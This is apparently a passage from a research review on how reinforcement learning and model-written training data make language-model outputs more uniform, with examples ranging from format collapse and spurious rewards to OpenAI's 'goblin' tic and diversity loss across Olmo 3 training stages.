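The format that became dominant was usually the one in which the model was most accurate at the start, even if it was not the most common. In one mixture, 62% of the initial answers followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, yet TinyGSM's format became dominant. The update rule in the previous section can produce this result. If TinyGSM answers were right 40% of the time, OpenMathInstruct1 answers 20% and the rest 10%, the average reward would be about 0.25. TinyGSM's advantage would be +0.15 and OpenMathInstruct1's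 −0.05, so OpenMathInstruct1's format would become less common.

Two results do not fit this pattern. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial mix of formats hardly changed and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell. With GRPO, the same model's accuracy collapsed and never recovered. The billion-parameter model trained on all three collections converged on prose, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM, and it finished with higher accuracy than the small model. Initial accuracy is evidently not enough to predict which format will dominate. How quickly the model improves within each format may also matter, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose.

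Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some of the small model's answers in prose, with about the same final accuracy. Under GRPO, the stronger penalty did not stop one format from taking over. A third method, expert iteration, repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on correct answers from its latest version. It produced only a mild shift towards one format but was also less effective. For one small model, accuracy stayed below 45% after three rounds, compared with 60% after PPO.

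These models are very small, and their formats are unusually easy to tell apart. The count of prose answers includes anything without recognisable code. But the experiment establishes that the winning template was already in the pretraining data and that reinforcement learning made it dominant, which studies of commercial models cannot establish.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

A format could spread because it produces more correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewarding correct answers was necessary. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with weaker or meaningless ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

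| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| An answer matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random draw with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in the required box | 13.8 |

The model often wrote its solutions as Python code, which it could not run. Before training, 65% of its solutions used code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with spurious rewards, the share using code rose to around 90% or higher. Accuracy also rose when Shao and colleagues encouraged code directly, through the prompt or the reward, so the accuracy gap was probably not only due to the model using code on easier problems.

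However, the shift to code cannot account for the whole gain. If every solution had contained code and the accuracy of solutions with code had stayed the same, the model would have solved 60.9% of the problems, a gain of 11.5 points. This is little more than half of the 21.4-point gain that random rewards produced.

The effect depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from rewards for wrong answers, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Reinforcement learning also has no general tendency to favour code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama almost never reasoned in code, before or after training. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, true rewards made code less common, while random rewards had no clear effect.

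It is still unclear why random rewards raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues at first left the question open, but in their February 2026 revision they attributed the gains to clipping, which leaves likely tokens more room to rise in probability than rare ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that this bias is too small to act as a useful learning signal. They find that clipping lowers entropy, but that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Qwen reasoning model, which contradicts the view that the effect is confined to Qwen-Math.

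Another explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this after reproducing the contrast between Qwen and Llama. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also describes the training as activating memorised shortcuts, and traces them to particular layers.

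*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints of OLMo 2 the same stored answers and the same random rewards. One still gained more, so luck in which answers received rewards cannot be the only cause. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

That dispute is about accuracy and is separate from the observed increase in code. Rewards assigned at random cannot favour Python, so in Qwen2.5-Math a style spread without being rewarded more than other styles.

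### Reasoning that would fit any problem

A shared format isn't necessarily a fault, since reasoning written as a Python function can still contain the right calculation for each problem. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied a worse case, which they call template collapse, where the content of the reasoning also stops depending on the problem. Their models were mostly versions of Qwen2.5, trained as agents that act in an environment and then observe the result. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid.

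Let X be the problem, including everything the agent has seen so far, and Z the reasoning it writes. The total variety of the reasoning then splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) is the entropy of the reasoning Z for a given problem X, averaged over problems. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much one can learn about the problem from the reasoning alone. Developers usually monitor only H(Z|X), which can stay high while I(X;Z) falls to zero.

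An example with four equally common problems shows the difference. In the table, the model uses each listed piece of reasoning equally often. The names come from Wang and colleagues, and all values are in bits.

| Regime | Reasoning the model writes | Entropy within a problem | Mutual information | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Four versions for each problem, none shared | 2 | 2 | 4 |
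| Template collapse | The same four versions for every problem | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Compressed reasoning | One version for each problem | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-entropy collapse | One version for every problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who asked the same question repeatedly would see equal variety in the first two rows. They would notice template collapse only by comparing answers to different questions.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of problems and several pieces of reasoning for each. The model calculates the probability of each piece of reasoning given every problem in the batch, and they count how often the problem that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 problems, reasoning that contained no information about its problem would be matched correctly 1.56% of the time. A second,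 continuous measure is the reasoning's log-probability per token given its own problem, minus the corresponding figure for the whole batch.

A model can pass this test just by quoting the problem in its reasoning. TinyGSM's format would score well because it copies out the question, even if the code that follows were the same for every problem. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model used what it quoted, though a low score is still good evidence of template collapse.

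Without countermeasures, the matching score fell early in training, well before the agents' success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information is therefore the better warning sign, but it leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. In one Sokoban run the agent solved only 16% of puzzles with a matching score of 0.91, while in another it solved 45% with a score of 0.36.

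### When all attempts earn the same reward

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to low reward variance, because equal rewards give the update no direction. They prove that the reward's contribution to the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a problem the model solves in half its attempts and 0.1 on one it solves in 99% of them, so the limit is a fifth as large on the easier problem.

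Wang and colleagues sorted problems into six groups by reward variance. In each group, they measured the reward's contribution to the update separately from that of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a term that rewards spread-out probabilities. The reward's contribution grew steadily with variance, while the contribution from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in every group. These terms therefore account for most of the update when the rewards hardly differ.

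Developers often add both terms to protect variety, but according to Wang and colleagues they can make reasoning depend less on the problem. The argument is clearest for the entropy bonus. Rearranging the identity shows that the change in mutual information equals the change in total entropy minus the change in entropy within a problem. If a bonus adds 1 bit of entropy within each problem but only 0.4 bits overall, mutual information falls by 0.6 bits. The model's reasoning then varies more across repeated attempts at the same problem, but differs less from one problem to another.

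The case against the KL penalty is weaker. If the reference model's reasoning depends on the problem, staying close to that model preserves the dependence, and Wang and colleagues prove a version of this. Their supplementary curves show that mutual information stays steady in runs with KL or entropy regularisation. Both terms can dominate when the reward gives no direction, but they do not always make the reasoning less dependent on the problem.

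The evidence for the role of reward variance is more direct. Wang and colleagues ranked Sokoban problems by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agents trained on the two quarters with the highest variance had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two with the lowest. The mutual-information score fell from 0.95 for the highest-variance quarter to 0.73 for the lowest.

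Their remedy is to skip problems on which the rewards barely differ. At each step the program ranks the problems by the variance of their rewards and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. Only these problems contribute to the update. The table shows peak success rates in per cent, first without filtering and then with it.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA (mathematics) | Countdown (arithmetic) |
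|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PPO | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |

Filtering raised the average for all nine text-only combinations of model and algorithm that Wang and colleagues tried, although it lowered 8 of the 36 individual results. It also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41% in a separate comparison, because fewer problems went into each update. Filtering works best when reward variance differs widely between problems. Its advantage disappeared in FrozenLake once at least 80% of the agent's moves had random outcomes, because the variance then came mostly from luck.

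### Routines that do not suit the problem

Much of a template can be useless for a given problem. A docstring that repeats the question does not help a function calculate the answer, and the value of code is less obvious when nothing will run it. *Mirage or Method?* found that Qwen2.5-7B used code even for logic puzzles. True rewards reduced its use of code on these puzzles, while format rewards and random rewards did not, so an informative reward can weaken a routine that does not suit the task.

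A more familiar complaint is that models check their work at length on trivial questions. A model may add two small numbers correctly, write "wait", and then check the sum several times. A reward for correctness alone does little to discourage this. Suppose that checking raises success from 50% to 60% on hard problems and makes no difference on easy ones. Training then favours checking on the hard problems and, on average, does not discourage it on the easy ones. Since the same network handles both, checking learned on hard problems can carry over to easy ones. A penalty for length would change this, but one strong enough to discourage pointless checks might also discourage useful ones.

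The word "wait" could become a stock marker if it often precedes a successful correction, because training then reinforces it along with the correct answer. Training also reinforces any unusual words nearby, which could make them recur in hidden reasoning, where no reader can mark them down. One could test whether "wait" marks a useful check or is only a stock phrase by comparing how often it appears on easy and hard problems, and how often the answer changes after it.

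Wang and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter during reinforcement learning in all eight agent environments they examined, and they interpret this as a sign of template collapse. Answer length alone is a poor test for templates, because they can be long routines or short formulas. Correct formatting is not much help either, since some of the agents followed the required format almost perfectly but had low mutual information.

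### Whether the range of solutions narrows

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR narrows what a model can do or mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Most of the argument rests on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 95% and lowers the rate on the harder one to zero. Average pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, rises from 16% to 47.5%, but average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

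*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass rates at large k, the number of attempts per problem, to argue that RLVR adds no reasoning capacity beyond the base model's. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) later found a similar pattern. Its GRPO-trained models beat the base model at small k, but the base model had caught up or moved ahead by 256 attempts. The trained models lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. The net loss is small, so GRPO changed which problems the models could solve more than it reduced their number. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs and leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

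The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a theoretical version of the argument, a proof that these algorithms cannot progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. The claim is true but has limited force, because no answer has a probability of exactly zero. In practice, progress depends on whether a correct answer turns up during training.

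*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can begin to solve new problems without learning any new kind of step, just by performing each step more reliably. If a solution needs 20 steps and each succeeds independently 60% of the time, the full solution succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, and pass@256 is below 1%. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, and pass@256 is practically 100%.

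The strongest experimental reply is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which attributes the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. That result needs a control, because the unchanged base model would also solve a few of them in a second set of attempts. A problem with a 0.5% success rate, for example, has a 28% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts. A second experiment avoids this difficulty. When the updates used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 over the whole of two difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Updates on problems with higher success rates could produce progressively larger declines.

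*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable choice of problems can take a model beyond its base. It notes that some of the more favourable findings come from measures that examine the reasoning as well as the answer. Examining the reasoning matters at large k because a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer 23% of the time. The base model's score at large k may therefore overstate how many problems it can solve by reasoning.

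The replies make it hard to maintain that RLVR can never enable a model to solve new problems, although ordinary training often does lower pass@256. But pass@k counts only the problems solved, so a model that stops using diagrams and does everything by algebra keeps the same score as long as the algebra works. In Zhao and colleagues' small model, three formats shrank to practically one, while pass@64 fell only slightly and majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by about five points.

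## How a rewarded habit spreads to other settings and later models

A reward given in one setting can change a model's answers in others, because the same weights produce all of them. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, so a habit can pass from one model to the next. The best-documented example in a deployed system is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", which appeared in answers on unrelated subjects.

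### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds a written instruction, called a system prompt, to each conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the goblins to a reward the company designed to train this personality.

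The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so both words may still have been very rare. If one answer in 100,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three in 100,000 would have contained it afterwards.

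The increase was larger in GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes "because ovens are filthy little goblins" among the lines that users reported. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. These figures imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. Training need not explain this gap. A prompt that asks for playful language would raise the rate even without training to use such language, and people who choose the Nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more often.

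OpenAI therefore compared answers that its models had generated during reinforcement learning. Answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received a higher Nerdy reward than answers to the same task containing neither word in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them with higher scores for the creature words. If either group were equally likely to score higher and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creature words about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

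It is less clear that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI says it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but does not say why these metaphors scored higher, by how much, or whether people or a model did the scoring, although Mother Jones mentions human evaluators. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and rescoring the answer would show whether the creature itself raised the score.

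### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. The absolute increases must have been very different. If 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.013% of other answers mentioned goblins at the start, doubling both rates would add 1 percentage point to the first and 0.013 to the second.

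We would expect equal proportional growth if training had raised the logit of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. Adding 0.69 to the logit of a rare word roughly doubles its probability, whether that probability was 1% or 0.01%. A model that had learned to mention goblins only under the Nerdy prompt would have shown growth only there. The pattern therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but a second reward that favoured whimsical answers everywhere could also have produced it. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

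OpenAI also proposes a five-step feedback loop that would carry the habit from one round of training to the next. Its evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step in the loop | OpenAI's evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | The reward's stated purpose | Nothing important |
| Some rewarded answers contain a tic | The comparison of answers to the same task | The size of the advantage, and its cause |
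| The tic becomes more common in rollouts | Mention rates during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | A run without the reward |
| Developers use rollouts as SFT data | Many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | Their number, and which model wrote them |
| The model produces the tic more readily | More creature words in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 | A run without those examples |

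Imitation alone would not make a habit grow, because SFT moves the model towards the rate in its data and no further. Growth requires something that favours the tic again in each round. For a rare word, a simple model of the loop is

next rate = g × [f × r + (1 − f) × h]

where r is the previous model's rate, f is the share of SFT answers that the previous model wrote, h is the rate in the remaining answers, and g is the factor by which reinforcement learning multiplies the rate. Under a KL penalty, a fixed reward advantage does multiply the odds of a habit by a fixed factor, as the formula for the best policy implies.

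As an invented example, suppose that half the SFT answers come from the previous model and that reinforcement learning triples the rate of a habit. A habit that starts at rate h rises to 3h, 6h and 10.5h in three successive models. If the developers then remove the reward but keep using the old model's answers, the rate falls to about 5.8h and 3.4h in the next two models, so the habit fades gradually. If only a fifth of the answers came from the previous model, the rate would never pass 6h, even with the reward in place. The carryover between models would be stronger if developers kept only high-scoring rollouts, since the habit would then be more common in the SFT data than in the old model's ordinary answers.

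### The return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This fits the earlier figures, which imply that total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users had received answers with the ordinary rate of goblins. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

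GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* quotes a user who complained that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. OpenAI searched the model's SFT data and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a raw count of animal names would overstate the problem.

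The rise in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is weaker evidence for the SFT part of the loop, because OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward. If it did, the reward alone could have caused the rise. Nevertheless, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports the feedback loop as the established cause.

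For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction forbidding the model to mention these creatures, or any other animals, unless they were clearly relevant to the request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported the ban, which was in a prompt that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. The instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the ban worked.

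OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't establish whether a model trained from the start without either the reward or the contaminated data would still have the goblin habit. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* is about swearing, a different habit, and the writer's impression that it has increased isn't evidence of its cause.

### Style in model-written training data

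Verbal habits can spread between different companies' models in the same way. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes making SFT data by keeping the prompts from an existing dataset and replacing the answers with those of a stronger model, the teacher. The model trained on these answers is the student. This is a common form of distillation, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) calls it widely adopted. Models also write many of the answers in preference data, including those in UltraFeedback. If reinforcement learning gave the teacher a verbal habit, a student can learn it from the text without being trained on that reward.

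Published recipes show that this text often comes from another company's models. Olmo 3 learned from DeepSeek and Qwen models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 2 among the models trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reports that Dream-7B's instruction data included answers from both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' output to train competitors, and both have reported attempts to collect it for that purpose.

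Jang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that style passes from teacher models to student models. Their method, SCOUT, counts sequences of three to five part-of-speech tags, much like Shaib and colleagues' syntactic templates. It averages the counts over many prompts to build a syntactic profile of each possible teacher, and drops the patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. It then measures how close a student's answers are to each profile and corrects for how close the other candidates are to that profile, because otherwise a candidate with a very ordinary style would appear to be the teacher of every student.

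In a controlled test, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned small student models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on answers from one of three teachers. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of the 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of the 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT accepted none of the others. Students built on the same starting model resembled different teachers, so the training answers must have caused the difference.

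A second test examined whether the style persists through later training. Other groups have further trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, itself a product of reinforcement learning, and released many descendants. Jang and colleagues examined twelve of them. Ten had gone through reward-based or self-play training without any more of R1's answers, and the other two had been trained on more of them. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher, out of ten candidates, for all twelve descendants on two sets of mathematical prompts and two of conversational ones. It also correctly ruled out R1 for the two original Qwen models. The twelve descendants are not independent cases because they come from the same two distilled models. But in thirteen other training histories, with five different teachers, the student also moved closer to its teacher during SFT, and at every later checkpoint it was still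 closer than it had been at the start.

Later training did not consistently strengthen the inherited style. Seven of the twelve descendants had a clearer R1 signature than their parents on one set of mathematical prompts, but only three did on the other. Further SFT on different data could make the original teacher impossible to identify. SCOUT also ignores vocabulary, so it could not detect inherited use of the word "goblin". Jang and colleagues showed that style passes from teacher to student, but not that R1 acquired its syntax through reinforcement learning.

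Students can inherit length as well as syntax from their teachers. *Learning to Learn from Context*, a 2026 paper on synthetic training data, compared students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. Each student's reasoning and answers were about as long as its teacher's. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on CL-bench, a test of learning from context, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of any student. The best student, at 22.8, had a mid-ranked teacher. A student can evidently copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without acquiring the teacher's ability.

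Some developers treat the transfer of style from teacher to student as a nuisance. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) proposes taking from the teacher only the tokens that carry ability and letting the student write the stylistic ones. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out that SFT makes the student imitate the teacher's reasoning word for word, whereas reinforcement learning on problems the teacher wrote leaves the student to find its own wording. The paper offers this as a comment on the two methods and did not test whether they affect style differently.

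Models can still be told apart despite borrowed training data, even when they share habits such as the river metaphor for time. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified whether text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The differences lay mostly in word choice and persisted after another model had rewritten or translated the text, so paraphrasing a teacher's answers may not remove its habits from the training data. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) report that distilled models also keep recognisable traces of their own.

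Data cannot explain every such difference. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on the same data could still be told apart, even when they differed only in something as small as the random seed. A phrase shared by two models is therefore better evidence of a common source than one model's unusual phrase is of a particular reward.

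### The path through people

A habit could also return to models through human writing if people use chatbots to write, or pick up their phrases, and developers then train on the resulting text. Research supports the first step, from chatbots to human writing, much better than the second, from that writing back to models.

In an early experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 writers produced 300 short essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the main points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike. The text people typed themselves was unaffected, so the increase came from the text the model supplied, which was about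 a third of each essay. InstructGPT had also been through supervised training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

A much larger study, of more than 880,000 texts, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. The authors' version, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), measured how much the complexity of writing varied between texts, rather than overlap in words or ideas. After ChatGPT's launch, this variance declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. Estimated AI use predicted the later changes in the Reddit stories and abstracts but not in the news articles, which were the only collection with a significant immediate drop at the launch.

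The timing alone cannot establish a cause, so Sourati and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They report that variance fell significantly, by 21% to 50%, while the meaning stayed largely intact. In one combination of model, prompt and genre, variance rose, but not significantly.

Human speech may be changing too. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined 740,249 hours of content and found words such as "delve" and "meticulous" becoming more common in everyday conversation. If people adopt the words that models overuse, the human baseline rises and the measured overuse shrinks, even if the models have not changed.

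Padmakumar and He warn of the risk that future models will be trained on homogenised text. Sourati and colleagues predict that the trend "will only intensify" as such text enters training data, but neither team trained a model to test this. A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical base models, one on text from before ChatGPT and one on later text from the same sources, and compare their use of suspect words. Existing base models provide only limited evidence. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, the base version of Llama 3.2-3B, released in 2024, hardly ever used "nuanced", so the word had not become a general habit in that model. But the model was continuing abstracts from 2020, which may have kept it close to older usage, and newer base models have had more chatbot prose to learn from.

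## How much of the sameness comes from reinforcement learning and how much from earlier training

Early research mostly attributed the sameness to the training stages that use rewards or preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that models gave less varied output after RLHF than after SFT, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) compared the stages and concluded that the reward step caused the loss of variety in creative tasks.

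Later papers disagreed about which training stage reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study of story writing that found the steepest drop at DPO, and a study of reasoning that attributed the drop to SFT. They also cite *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) as finding that SFT had little effect. These papers used different models, tasks and training data, so the data, rather than the stage, may explain the conflicting results. A comparison that starts from the SFT model also cannot measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

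### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Karouzos and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following one model family from the base model onwards. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. The table covers how similar in meaning a model's answers to the same prompt were, measured by the average embedding distance between sixteen answers. Each change is in percentage points of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

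| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct models answer without writing out their reasoning. The six RL-Zero models were trained by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to the base model.

The SFT stage for Instruct began from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. Diversity had by then fallen to 38% of the base level, and the second round of SFT raised it to 62%. The −38 in the table, which makes SFT appear to cause most of the loss and reinforcement learning hardly any, therefore combines a loss of 62 points with a recovery of 24. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that diversity recovered because the new examples came from more sources, but they acknowledge that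 retraining a collapsed model could have the same effect.

Expressing every change as a share of the base level also attributes more of the loss to whichever stage comes first. DPO removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points of diversity, or 37%. In Think, where SFT had left only 38 points, DPO removed 4, or 11%. If DPO had come first, it might have accounted for much more of the loss. The two lines also ended with similar amounts of diversity despite their different routes, so a stage's share of the loss depends partly on how much diversity earlier stages left.

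Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines where the collapse happens, and advise developers to draw SFT answers from more than one or two models. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of sources while holding everything else fixed. Instruct had more sources than Think and still finished with slightly less diversity.

Reinforcement learning has a small effect on average, but the effect varies widely between tasks. On GSM8K's word problems, the final stage of Instruct lowered diversity by 37 points, Instruct's largest loss on any task at any stage after SFT. In Think, the same stage increased diversity on most tasks, mainly code and summaries.

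The RL-Zero models may have changed very little in training, which would weaken what looks like the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning does not cause sameness. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. When a language model judged their stories against the base model's, they won about half the time, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of the time. Training that hardly affects how well a model answers may not affect how varied its answers are either. In Zhao and colleagues' small models, by contrast, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised accuracy and made one format dominant.

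RL-Zero's rewards also covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and a general mixture, and none were designed to improve stories. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base level on average, and those rewarded for code kept 88%.

### Wording and meaning can move in opposite directions

The table shows variety in meaning, but many complaints about chat models concern wording. Over post-training as a whole, lexical variety, measured by EAD, held steady or rose even as the answers became more alike in meaning. During the reinforcement learning stage, however, EAD fell on nearly all tasks. In Think, this last stage therefore made the wording more uniform but the meaning slightly more varied.

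The fall is easier to interpret than the earlier rise because it does not depend on the base model, whose low sampling temperature may have reduced its EAD. One would still need to count particular phrases before and after the final stage to know whether reinforcement learning had strengthened any familiar habits.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some loss of variety is welcome. Suppose a base model answers a question sixteen times, and eight answers are right while the other eight each contain a different mistake. If training removes the mistakes, the answers become more alike even if the correct ones vary as much as before.

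Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the loss of errors from the loss of variety among correct answers. They measured the average distance between all sixteen answers and between only the correct ones, then compared how far each had fallen from the base model. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey formal instructions, 83% of the overall drop also appeared among the correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for the programming tasks in MBPP and less than 10% for those in HumanEval. The narrowing therefore came mostly from losing acceptable alternatives on IFEval and mostly from losing errors on HumanEval.

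On HumanEval, correct programs remained about as varied as before when measured by ordinary sentence embeddings, but Think's correct programs were fairly similar in structure. A sentence encoder may not detect that two programs share the same loops and branches.

The loss of correct alternatives reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. On the algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a version of Think that could not write out its reasoning both answered about 49% correctly. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. This calculation can't be done for stories or letters, which have no agreed set of correct answers.

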